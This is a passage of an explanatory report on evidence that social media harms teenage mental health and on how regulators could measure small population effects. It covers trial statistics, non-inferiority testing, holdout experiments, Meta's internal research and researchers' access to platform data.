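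The effects found in the trials leave much of the rise in depression unexplained. If depression scores follow a bell curve, a rise from 12% to 29% in the share scoring above a fixed cut-off corresponds to a shift of about 0.6 SD. The largest effect in the 2020 trial, 0.111 SD for young women on Instagram, is less than a fifth of that. For social media to be the main cause, its effect on a whole generation of younger girls would have to be several times its effect on individual young women. Nobody has measured the effect on a generation, but it could be that large, since women in the trial gave up one platform for five weeks, while a girl born in 2008 has had all of them throughout adolescence.

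### Why Odgers and Orben doubt it

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature* in 2024. She wrote that hundreds of researchers, including her, had looked for the large effects he describes and had mostly found no effects, or small and mixed ones. She thought studies that followed teenagers over time pointed more towards troubled teenagers turning to social media than towards social media causing the trouble. She worried that blaming phones would draw attention away from causes such as poverty, violence and family breakdown.

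The sceptics' best-known figure comes from a 2019 study by Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, and Andrew Przybylski. In surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents, digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and Twenge replied that this figure combined social media with television and computer games, and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation nearer 0.2.

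The 2020 trial casts doubt on both numbers. Allcott and colleagues applied the usual methods to their own data, comparing heavier users with lighter ones and following the same people over time. The resulting estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. If that holds for teenagers too, neither side can rely much on its correlation, whether it is 0.06 used to argue that social media is harmless or 0.2 used to argue that it does damage.

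Sceptics also question the argument from timing, because many things changed in the early 2010s. In 2011, for example, US health officials recommended yearly depression screening for adolescent girls, and more screening finds more cases. This explains some of the rise in diagnoses, but less of the rise in symptoms reported in surveys that ask every girl the same questions.

Orben's position is more qualified than the 2019 number suggests. In 2022 she and her colleagues found that British girls who used more social media between the ages of 11 and 13 tended to be less satisfied with life a year later, as did boys who used more at 14 and 15. These findings are also correlations, but they suggest that a trial on adults may miss the ages that matter. Orben is now helping to lead a trial in Bradford, in northern England, with about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, which is close to the ages identified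 in the 2022 study. The trial limits social media for some year groups and not for others, so friends cut back together, which addresses Haidt's complaint about individuals who quit alone.

On present evidence, using one of these platforms probably harms adults' mental health on average, but probably by less than 0.1 standard deviations. The effect on young adolescents is unknown. Haidt's larger figure for a whole generation is a reasonable hypothesis that no study has yet been able to test.

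### Rose's argument about small shifts

*Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), by the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, gives the classic reason for taking effects as small as 0.05 SD seriously. Rose argued that the reason a particular patient fell ill can differ from the reason a population has so many ill people. He imagined a country where everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day. Researchers there who compared people with and without lung cancer would find no difference in smoking, and would conclude that the disease was inherited. They would have to look at another country to find the cause.

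Something similar may be true of teenagers. When almost all of a girl's classmates use social media, comparing heavier users with lighter ones could miss most of its effect on all of them. This part of Rose's argument supports Haidt's position.

Rose also argued that many people at slightly raised risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. For example, most babies with Down's syndrome have mothers under 35, because younger women have most of the babies, even though the risk is much higher for each older mother.

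Suppose 2 million of 20 million teenagers (10%) score above the cut-off on a depression questionnaire. If scores follow a bell curve, the cut-off is 1.28 SD above the average. If social media worsens every teenager's score by 0.05 SD, the cut-off is only 1.23 SD above the new average, and about 10.9% of teenagers score above it. That is roughly 180,000 more teenagers.

The sum depends on several assumptions. The shift has to be an effect of social media and not of something else. The scores have to follow a bell curve near the cut-off, whereas real depression scores tend to bunch near zero with a long tail, so fewer or more people may be waiting just below the line. The extra 180,000 are also the number above the line at any one time, not new cases each year. Above all, the sum assumes that everyone gets worse by the same amount. Changing that assumption changes the answer enormously:

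| Who gets worse, and by how much | Average shift | Extra teenagers above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by 0.05 SD | 0.05 SD | 181,000 |
| A random 5%, by 0.05 SD | 0.0025 SD | 9,000 |
| A random 5%, by 1 SD | 0.05 SD | 289,000 |
| 5%, all of them above the cut-off already, by 1 SD | 0.05 SD | 0 |
| 55%, by 0.5 SD, while the other 45% improve by 0.5 SD | 0.05 SD | 726,000 |

Four of the five rows have the same average shift, but the number of extra cases ranges from zero to almost 750,000. The row with no extra cases is arguably the worst outcome, because a million depressed teenagers become much more depressed. A regulator who knows only that the average fell by 0.05 SD therefore can't tell how many people crossed the cut-off. Researchers can find out by comparing the share of people above the cut-off in each group of a trial, but the 2020 trial, which used three questions about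 mood, wasn't designed for that.

The remedy depends on how the harm is distributed. If everyone's mental health gets slightly worse, a rule has to change the product for everyone. If a small group gets much worse, it would be better to find the people affected, such as a girl whose feed has filled with dieting videos, and change their feeds. A rule for all 20 million people would then mostly burden those who were fine.

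Rose's method of multiplying a small average effect by a large population also magnifies errors. If people who quit Facebook report feeling 0.05 SD better only because they expect to, the same calculation would count 180,000 cases that don't exist. Most studies could not detect a bias that small. When effects are this small, a regulator needs much better evidence that they are real than it would for a large effect, even though the number of people at stake may be the same.

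Rose recognized that mass prevention benefits each person so little that even a small drawback or risk can outweigh the gain. The Australian teenagers who gave up their accounts lost touch with friends, which could easily outweigh a gain of 0.05 SD. Changing how a feed ranks posts would disrupt their lives less, since they would keep their accounts and could stay in touch with friends.

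## Can population effects be measured well enough to regulate on?

Trials of quitting social media have mostly found effects below 0.1 SD, and ranking probably accounts for only part of them. A limit on the harm a feed does would therefore depend on measuring differences of perhaps 0.05 or 0.02 SD. A company with a hundred million users can detect differences that small, but it has more trouble measuring how users affect one another and harms that take longer to build up than most experiments last.

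### How many answers a test needs

The number of survey answers that a randomised comparison needs depends mostly on the size of the effect:

n = 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in SD, and n is the number of answers needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, 0.84 corresponds to the 80% power, and the 2 is there because both groups' averages are uncertain. Halving the effect quadruples the number of answers needed.

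| Effect to detect | Answers per group | People to ask per group if 5% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | 174 | 3,500 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 126,000 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,200 | 784,000 |

University researchers can rarely recruit enough people to detect the effects at the bottom of this table. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a trial in which people gave up AI chatbots. The researchers recruited 625 people so that they could detect an effect of 0.3 SD even if a fifth dropped out, and offered each $22.25 for completing the surveys. To detect an effect of 0.02 SD with the same design, they would have needed 225 times as many people, or about 141,000, and more than $3 million for survey payments alone. A platform with 100 million users could get a sample that large by sending a questionnaire to 1.6% of them.

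Researchers need fewer participants if they also survey the same people before the experiment. Some people are always more cheerful than others, and subtracting what the earlier answers predict removes much of that variation. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.6, the number needed falls by 36% (the square of 0.6), from 39,200 per group to about 25,100. Companies already do this with behavioural records. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese video app Kuaishou removed 94% of the variance from an estimate of user retention. Mood is much less predictable than whether someone will keep opening an app, so the method would help less with surveys.

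Small groups are harder to measure, even for a large company. Lubin and Gilbert want platforms with 50 million users to report results for key subgroups every quarter. Suppose girls aged 13 to 15 make up 3% of such a platform's users, or 1.5 million, and the company keeps 1% of them in a holdout group on the old version. If 5% of those 15,000 girls answer a survey, the company gets 750 responses. It can survey far more girls on the current version, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the holdout group, and the 15.7 in the formula falls to about 7.85. The smallest effect the company can reliably detect is then about 0.10 SD, which is larger than most of the effects that trials have found. To detect 0.05 SD, it would have to hold out about 63,000 girls, or 4% of them, which is feasible only if it plans for this before the experiment starts.

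### People who don't answer

A 5% response rate doesn't by itself bias the comparison. The people who answer may be unusual, but random assignment should make them equally unusual in both groups, unless the feed affects who answers.

Suppose 20% of the teenagers in a holdout group are depressed, and 5% of both depressed and other teenagers answer a survey. A new feed raises the depressed share to 23% but makes depressed users less willing to answer, so only 4% of them do, while the rate for other teenagers stays at 5%. Depressed teenagers then make up 19.3% of respondents on the new feed. The survey would show a slight improvement, although three more teenagers in every hundred had become depressed.

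Long experiments lose many participants. In the six-month test of alternative rankings by Stray and colleagues, 16,823 people answered the opening survey, 5,700 the second and 3,739 the last. The researchers found no significant difference between those who left and those who stayed. This is reassuring, but imbalances too small to notice can still distort the results of a trial meant to detect effects of about 0.03 SD.

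Evaluators can check whether nonresponse biases a survey by paying a random sample of the people who didn't answer much more to take part, then comparing their answers with everyone else's. They should also follow everyone they assigned to a feed, including people who stopped using it. If a feed makes some girls so miserable that they delete the app, a survey of current users will leave them out and make the feed look better than it is. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collect the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, and warn that short experiments include too many very active users and can miss inactive ones entirely.

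### When "no significant harm" proves nothing

Suppose a company estimates that its new feed lowers well-being by 0.01 SD, with a standard error of 0.02 SD. The standard error is roughly how far an estimate tends to stray from the truth by chance, and it would be this size with about 5,000 answers per group. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from a gain of 0.03 SD to a loss of 0.05 SD.

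The interval includes zero, so the company can truthfully report that it found no statistically significant harm. But the interval also includes a loss of 0.04 SD. If the regulator's limit is 0.03 SD, the company hasn't shown that its feed complies.

A rule that passes every product without significant harm also rewards bad research, because a survey of too few people will hardly ever find anything significant. Medical regulators deal with the same difficulty through non-inferiority testing, in which a company has to show that its product is not worse than the alternative by more than a fixed margin. EMA, the European Union's medicines agency, recommends setting the margin before the trial and requiring the whole confidence interval to lie on the safe side of it. The two rules can give opposite verdicts on the same result:

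| Estimated harm | Standard error | 95% interval | "No significant harm" | "Harm below 0.03 SD" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 SD | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.05 | Pass | Fail |
| 0.05 SD | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.11 | Pass | Fail |
| 0.01 SD | 0.005 | just above 0 to 0.02 | Fail | Pass |
| 0.05 SD | 0.01 | 0.03 to 0.07 | Fail | Fail |

The third row describes a company that surveyed 80,000 people per group and found a real but tiny harm. The first rule penalizes the company for measuring carefully enough to detect that harm, whereas a company can pass the second rule only by measuring carefully.

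The sample size formula also works for non-inferiority tests if d is the distance between the true effect and the limit on harm. With a limit of 0.03 SD, a test of a harmless feed needs about 17,400 answers per group to have an 80% chance of showing that any harm is below the limit. If the feed causes 0.01 SD of harm, the distance is 0.02 SD and the test needs about 39,200.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried regulating on a measured population effect. Its *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) asked companies to show that a new drug for type 2 diabetes did not raise the risk of heart attacks and strokes too far. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8, which ruled out an increase of 80% or more. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below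 1.3. The FDA added that a point estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was below 1.8.

Companies ran many large trials, and none found an increased risk of ischaemic events, which are caused by blocked blood flow, while some found a reduced risk. The FDA therefore withdrew the rule in *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) and asked instead for enough patients with enough exposure, including at least 1,500 who took the drug for a year and 600 with established heart disease. Whether the trials were worthwhile is debatable, since they found no danger but did reveal benefits. The lessons for feeds are that a regulator can start with a loose limit and tighten it, and should drop a test that keeps finding no harm. For example, a platform might have to rule out a harm of 0.1 SD before releasing a feature to everyone, which takes 1,570 answers per group, and then rule out a harm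 of 0.03 SD within the following year.

Non-inferiority testing conflicts with part of Lubin and Gilbert's proposal. They would restrict a product only after someone had demonstrated harm, whereas a non-inferiority rule makes the company demonstrate that any harm is small. Their approach would let many harmful feeds through because the evidence was thin, while a non-inferiority rule would delay some harmless ones, especially on smaller platforms that can't collect 17,000 answers.

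### Twenty subgroups

Averages can hide harm to a minority, so a regulator will want separate results for groups such as girls, heavy users and people with a history of depression. But each extra test adds a chance of error. Suppose a feed is harmless and the regulator runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the regulator repeats the tests every quarter, the chance over a year is 98%. Real subgroups overlap, so the true chance is usually somewhat lower.

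The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each result must be significant at the 0.25% level. This needs about 1.9 times as many answers for the same power. Alternatively, the regulator could act only when the same group shows harm in two separate surveys. The chance of a false alarm across all 20 groups then falls to about 5%, but the chance of catching a real effect falls from 80% to 64%, and any real harm continues for another quarter.

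Non-inferiority tests have the opposite problem. If a harmless feed has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 tests, it has only about a 1% chance of passing them all, so a regulator who demanded proof of safety for each subgroup would fail almost every product. To raise the chance of passing all 20 to 80%, the company would need roughly 2.3 times as many answers from every group.

It makes more sense to name three or four groups in advance, based on earlier evidence, and treat a surprising result in any other group as a reason for a new trial. Stray and colleagues did something similar with outcomes, registering ten before the experiment and reporting that three changed significantly. If none of their rankings had affected anything and the tests were independent, three or more significant results would have occurred by chance only about 1% of the time.

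### Friends on the other version

Members of a holdout group still have friends on the new ranking and see posts written to suit it. This interference usually makes the two groups more alike, so the experiment understates the effect of the change.

Min and colleagues ran two experiments at the same time on Kuaishou to test a set of changes meant to make people share more videos, such as a new order for the friends' icons in the sharing menu. When they assigned individual users at random, the estimated increase in sharing was 7.8%. When they assigned whole clusters of users who interact with one another, it was 26.6%. In the first experiment, people with the new version sent videos to people in the comparison group, who sent videos back, so sharing rose in both groups and the gap between them shrank. The first estimate was therefore about 70% lower than the second.

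The company's software grouped about 370 million users into 73,340 clusters, averaging about 5,000 people each, based on whom they followed, messaged and shared with. But only 44.7% of shares stayed inside a cluster, so the larger estimate may also be too low. Sharing is an extreme case because it always involves someone else, whereas sleep lost to autoplay mostly affects the person watching.

Assigning people by cluster reduces interference but makes an experiment less precise, because people in the same cluster resemble one another. If 2% of the variation in mood lies between clusters, the answers from one cluster, however many there are, carry no more information than 50 independent answers. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD therefore takes at least 126 clusters in each group, and detecting 0.02 SD takes 784. Kuaishou has plenty of clusters, and Meta and LinkedIn have also used them, according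 to *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026). But if a regulator randomly assigned 25 American states to each version, and 2% of the variation in mood lay between states, the experiment couldn't reliably detect an effect below about 0.11 SD. Adjusting for each state's earlier results would make the experiment more precise.

Assigning rankings by clusters of friends also does little to isolate effects on creators, because their posts reach strangers outside any one cluster. Measuring how creators respond to a ranking would still take an experiment on whole markets.

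Interference also complicates the evidence on mental health. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, cite a Facebook experiment with a message that let users tell their friends they had voted. It produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 among their friends. A study that ignored the friends would have found less than a fifth of the total. Amy Orben, whose work sceptics about social media harm often cite, is a co-author. The paper doesn't claim that the full effect is always larger, because reactions among users can also dampen or reverse a change.

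Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, lists several ways social media could harm a girl who never uses it. Her friends may show her the posts, their low mood may spread to her, they may leave her out of plans they make online, and schools and clubs may come to assume that everyone has an account. A trial in which individual girls quit while their friends stay on can't measure these effects, so Felton recommends randomising whole groups such as schools. He takes no position on whether social media caused the rise in teenage depression, but argues that small effects in existing trials are weak evidence that it didn't.

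A regulator has an easier question to answer if it only wants to know whether a company's latest ranking is worse than the last one. Nobody in a ranking experiment has to quit the platform, so the holdout users keep their friends and their invitations. But the experiment still misses any effects of the new ranking that reach holdout users through their friends.

### Products that people wish nobody used

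A person may choose to use a product and still be worse off because it exists. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students who used TikTok or Instagram how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The students had a reason to answer honestly because they knew they might get a real offer of a random amount, but only if it was at least as much as they had asked for. On average, TikTok users wanted $55 and Instagram users $47.

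The researchers then asked the same students how much they would value deactivating the platform for every participating student at their university, including themselves. The average TikTok user would now pay $24 for this and the average Instagram user $6, while students who didn't use the platforms would pay even more. The researchers also asked users who wished the platform could be turned off for everyone why they still used it. The most common reason was fear of missing out, which 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users gave as their main motive.

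The result doesn't seem to reflect a general dislike of technology, because students put a clearly positive value on map apps in the same exercise. Its size is less certain, because 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform in the exercise with money, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram the figures were 46% and 57%. The researchers promised to deactivate accounts across the campus only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the work, reports that participants in the Instagram study put the chance of reaching that target at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely gave the platforms a lower value, so the published figures may understate the trap. College students may also differ from 14-year-olds.

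This strengthens Haidt and Twenge's objection to trials in which people quit alone, which can get even the direction of an effect wrong. It also weakens a common defence of the platforms, that people wouldn't use them every day if they did harm. The experiment provides less evidence about ranking, because it measured the value of whole platforms. But some features put pressure on people through their friends. For example, two people have to message each other every day to keep a streak going. A company should test such a feature by removing it for groups of friends together.

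### Harms that take years

According to Sigerson and colleagues, company experiments typically last between three days and three months, and only a minority of platforms are known to run some tests of single features for longer. Short experiments are less risky than they may seem. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months. Microsoft's researchers found no case in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

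The exceptions include the kind of change that regulators care about. Facebook once removed some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of a holdout group. A company that looked only at activity and viewing time in the first month would have kept the clickbait and the trashy videos.

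Even when an effect keeps its direction, it may take time to appear. The experts report that on social media, a ranking change takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect grows smoothly towards its full size, a two-week test would measure about 29% of it and a three-month test about 88%. These figures are for app use, and a feed's effect on depression could appear much more slowly, at a rate that is unknown.

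Some harm may also persist after its cause is gone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare trials of quitting social media with asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language app, to stop for a week. The users would still speak the language, so a careless researcher would conclude that Duolingo had taught them nothing. Similarly, if a feed taught a girl to compare her body with other people's, a month without it may not end the habit. This is another reason to include new users in experiments.

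Companies often predict long-run effects from short-run measures, which statisticians call surrogates. Lubin's 2025 plan for courts does something similar, using bad experiences and lost sleep as surrogates for depression. Sigerson and colleagues warn that surrogates learned from surveys or records without an experiment are usually biased, because people who differ on the short-run measure differ in other ways too. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, surrogates learned this way often gave wrong estimates and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong. Learning the link from past experiments is better, but it requires at least as many long experiments as there are short-run measures in the prediction, and few companies have that many. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a long experiment.

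During a long holdout, the company keeps changing the version it compares with the old one. After a year, the gap between the groups reflects hundreds of changes, some of which may have cancelled out. That makes it hard for an engineer to tell what to fix, but it matters less to a regulator enforcing a limit on total harm, who needs only the combined effect.

### Compared with what?

An experiment measures the difference between two conditions, so its result depends on which two are compared. Stray (2022), in *Three Challenges for Recommender Regulation*, argues that no neutral feed exists to serve as a baseline. A bill in the US Congress would have protected platforms from liability if they sorted posts by date, alphabetically, at random, or by ratings or number of views. Stray objects that sorting by date rewards whoever posts most, and that sorting by popularity can favour what is already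 popular over what is good.

Twitter came closest to having a baseline. When it introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old feed, and researchers later compared how widely tweets spread in the two groups. But the new ranking also affected the 1%, because they followed accounts whose owners had adapted to it. Stray argues that a chronological baseline makes no sense for services such as YouTube, Google News and Spotify.

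A regulator therefore has to choose a comparison to suit the question:

| Compared with | Question answered | What the comparison misses |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter's version | Did the latest changes do harm? | Harm that was already there |
| A version frozen years ago | Did all the changes since then do harm? | Harm in the frozen version |
| A newest-first feed | Is this ranking worse than a simple one? | Harm common to both |
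| No access at all | Does the whole product do harm? | Which part is responsible |

The frozen version suits a legal limit best, because it is definite and a company can't lower its standard a little each quarter. But it favours whoever had the worst feed when the rule began, because a platform that had already dropped its most harmful features would have less room to improve. Comparing several plausible rankings and requiring the company to use one of the less harmful ones would avoid this without requiring anyone to call a feed neutral, but it would put the regulator much closer to choosing the ranking.

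Most teenagers use several platforms, so a limit on each company can miss the platforms' combined effect. If four apps each lower a girl's well-being by 0.02 SD, and the effects add up, she is 0.08 SD worse off, although each company complies with a limit of 0.03 SD. No single company can measure this total, because each controls only its own feed. If the companies ran their holdouts at the same time, an independent survey of people who use all four apps could estimate the combined effect. Some of them would by chance be on the old version of two or three apps, and their answers would show whether the effects add up. The survey would need a way to match people's accounts without revealing them to rival companies.

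### Which harms remain measurable

The easiest harms to measure are those that appear quickly in a platform's own records. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign on a video platform that changed at most one in 400 of the videos recommended to each treated user. During the campaign week, total use rose by about 2% and use at night by nearly 15%. The company could measure the effect on everyone because it didn't need a questionnaire. Late-night use is a fairly direct sign of lost sleep, though not itself an injury.

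Surveys can also detect changes in people's recent experiences. Stray and colleagues asked people about their experiences on the platforms over the previous two weeks and detected a decline of 0.038 SD. They note that changes in ranking tend to affect answers to such questions more readily than answers to questions about attitudes. A limit on how often teenagers report bullying, unwanted advances or feeling worse about their bodies would therefore be easier to enforce than a limit on depression. An investigator would still have to show that these experiences matter for health.

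The largest platforms can measure effects on depression in large groups if the holdout lasts many months and the effect is at least about 0.03 SD. For the heaviest 1% of users, on whom Lubin thinks the worst harm falls, an ordinary 1% holdout can detect only larger effects. On a platform with 100 million users, it would contain 10,000 of these heavy users. If 500 of them answered the survey, the smallest reliably detectable effect would be about 0.125 SD, which is still small enough to catch a severe harm of 0.5 SD or more.

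Most experiments are too small to detect effects on rare injuries. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 teenagers need hospital treatment for self-harm in a year, and a feed raises the number to 12. To detect the difference, researchers would need to follow about 4.3 million teenagers in each group for a year, with access to their medical records. Companies and courts can investigate such cases one by one, as they do now, but a statistical limit on these injuries would detect almost nothing.

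Effects on a whole society are the hardest to test. Stray and colleagues found that people whose feeds they had changed became slightly more trusting of others, by 1.7 points out of 100. A trial of individuals can measure this direct effect on users, but not what happens when newspapers and politicians also adapt to a ranking. There are too few comparable countries to measure that precisely by experimenting on whole countries. The best substitute is the method economists used to study Facebook's arrival at American colleges. A regulator could improve on it by making companies release major ranking changes in different regions at randomly chosen dates, a few months apart. Companies already release many features gradually, so this would add little burden beyond the delay.

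## Who chooses the measure, holds the data and runs the experiment?

Holdouts, staggered releases and surveys of depression all need a company's cooperation, because only the company can decide which users get which feed. But regulators and people suing the company may use the results as evidence against it. Meta has done more of this research than most companies are known to have, and its experience suggests why others might avoid doing it.

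### What Instagram's researchers found

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving. Some were slides by researchers who had surveyed and interviewed teenagers about Instagram. "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls," one team wrote in 2019. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British and 6% of American users traced the wish to kill themselves to Instagram.

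Facebook replied that "one in three" referred to girls who already had body image issues. If half of all girls had such issues, the figure would be one in six girls overall. For 11 of the 12 problems the researchers asked about, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse. Facebook also calculated that about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed had suicidal thoughts that they felt had started on Instagram. That share would be 10,000 in every million teenagers.

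Both sides relied on teenagers' own opinions of how Instagram had affected them, but a teenager can't know how she would have felt without the app. The survey was a good reason to run a randomised experiment, but it couldn't replace one.

Meta increasingly restricted safety research after the leak, according to Anneke Buffone, a former Meta researcher whose work on excessive use was among the leaked documents. During her nearly seven years at the company, her surveys produced a list of about a hundred recurring problems, from too many notifications to the feeling that Facebook was bad for one's mood. In Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's 2026 interview *Wir durften die entscheidenden Fragen nicht stellen* ("We weren't allowed to ask the decisive questions"), she says she could no longer ask certain questions and had to soften her conclusions. Meta dismissed her in 2025 and she has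 since testified against it in Tennessee, so she isn't a neutral witness.

### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen tested the effects of deactivating Facebook, in a project code-named Mercury. The public learned of it in November 2025 from a court filing by lawyers for American school districts. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), a reprinted Reuters report, quotes a finding from internal documents that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others.

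The lawyers allege that Meta then called off the study, published nothing and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. One staff researcher insisted that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another worried that bad results might leak after Meta had kept them quiet, and asked whether the company would then look like tobacco companies "doing research and knowing cigs were bad". This fuller version of the quotation comes from Tech Oversight (2025), an advocacy group critical of the large technology companies.

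Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the study stopped because its method was flawed. According to LegalReader, he explained that Mercury was a pilot to test whether a careful design could overcome expectation effects (people feeling better after quitting because they expect to), and that the design could not. Fast Company quotes him as saying the result "doesn’t show anything about the actual effect of using the platform".

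The objection is scientifically reasonable, since people who quit Facebook know they have quit. But it applies equally to the six-week trial that Meta helped academics run before the 2020 election, and economists published those results while acknowledging the weakness. Expectation effects can't justify withholding a result that could be published with a warning. Meta could have avoided expectation effects by changing the feeds of a random group without telling anyone, though this would have raised the problem of consent.

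The school districts further allege that Meta lied to Congress. In 2020 the Senate Judiciary Committee asked the company in writing whether it could determine if heavier use by teenage girls correlated with more depression or anxiety, and Meta allegedly answered that it couldn't. As reported, Mercury studied people who gave up Facebook, not teenage girls specifically, so it doesn't by itself prove the answer false. The Instagram slides addressed the committee's question more directly. Meta called the filing's quotations cherry-picked and, when the filing appeared, was asking the court to strike the underlying documents.

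In January 2020 Instagram tested hiding like counts, after research linked getting fewer likes to worse mental health among some teenagers, particularly girls. According to Platformer, state attorneys general alleged that Meta expected hidden likes to cut its advertising revenue by 1%, and then declined to make the setting the default. One percent of its 2020 sales was about $840 million. Meta has long maintained that the study's results were inconclusive, which may well be true. If so, the company was weighing an uncertain benefit to girls against a fairly precise estimate of its own loss, and only its staff could see both.

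### The advantage of not knowing

The states that sued Meta over teenagers' mental health relied heavily on its own research and messages, according to EPIC, a privacy group. The school districts' allegations against TikTok, Google and Snapchat are less detailed. Those companies may have done less harm, or they may have written less down. A general counsel at a rival platform could reasonably conclude that it is legally safer not to study harm at all. Recently unredacted documents suggest that Meta came to a similar view. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study teenagers' health while aiming to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt.

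Compulsory measurement would remove most of this advantage. If every large platform had to run the same holdouts, a company could no longer protect itself by not studying its effects, and companies that chose to study them would no longer be the only ones with embarrassing records. This is probably the best argument for the duty to measure that Lubin and Gilbert propose, and it holds even if feeds turn out to do little harm.

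A second safeguard would be a public register of experiments. Since 2007, American law has required drug companies to register most trials before they know the results and to post the results afterwards, usually within a year. This prevents a company from running five trials and publishing only the best one. But the law exempts the earliest and smallest trials. If Mercury was a pilot, as Meta says, a register for platforms with the same exemption could have missed it.

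Some people would also protect companies that look for problems. American pilots who report an unintentional mistake to a NASA-run scheme within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, and the reports have helped to find hazards. A similar protection for platforms would encourage research, but a broad version would deny plaintiffs the documents that won cases against Meta. A narrower version could stop lawyers from treating the decision to run a study as proof of guilt, while still letting them use the findings.

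### What outsiders can get

Independent researchers used to depend on free tools that companies could withdraw. Twitter ended its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

The EU has replaced some of this goodwill with a legal right. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers who study systemic risks two routes to data from the largest platforms. They can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts that anyone can see. For data that only the company holds, they must first apply to a national regulator, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, published by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, lists the conditions for this second route. Applicants must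 belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, request only the data the project needs and publish the results free of charge. Ireland's decisions matter most because most of the platforms have their European headquarters there.

Almost a year later, regulators had not approved any applications for data, according to notes by Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, on a September lecture by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Regulators were putting applications through several rounds of questions. The catalogues in which platforms must describe their data were superficial, so applicants had to guess what to ask for. A study of four platforms also needed four applications. Another obstacle is that the law never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating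 a floating signifier*, argues that platforms use this gap to offer only aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets.

Researchers' access to public data has also needed enforcement. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to improve that access and meet its transparency duties (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to carry out the plan (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE*, 2026).

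Researchers have asked in particular for the results of platforms' own experiments, which would be the most useful records for judging a feed's effects. But Article 40 covers data that a platform already holds, so if its experiments recorded only viewing time, researchers cannot use a request to learn how they affected users' sleep or mood. A platform also has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend a request if it thinks sharing the data would expose trade secrets.

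In the United States, senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Under earlier versions, the National Science Foundation would have reviewed research proposals, and platforms would have had to supply the data for approved ones. Lubin and Gilbert thought the bill was a good way to decide which researchers should get access, but they gave trials priority over access to records.

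Users could supply some of the missing data. The British taskforce, in a report by Boutopoulou, recommends clearer legal protection for collecting public data, an independent body to handle data that platforms hold, and better ways for people to donate their own. If teenagers donated their viewing histories and answered a survey, researchers could study their patterns of exposure without asking the company. But donors are volunteers, and their data include no randomized comparison.

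In Meta's 2020 election project, outside academics had the final say on what the papers concluded, but Meta's staff handled the raw data. The project's observer, Michael Wagner, called this "independence by permission" in *Science* in 2023. Outsiders who don't know how the system works can't easily account for changes to it, as the dispute over Meta's emergency changes to its feed illustrates.

### The auditor in Meta's settlement

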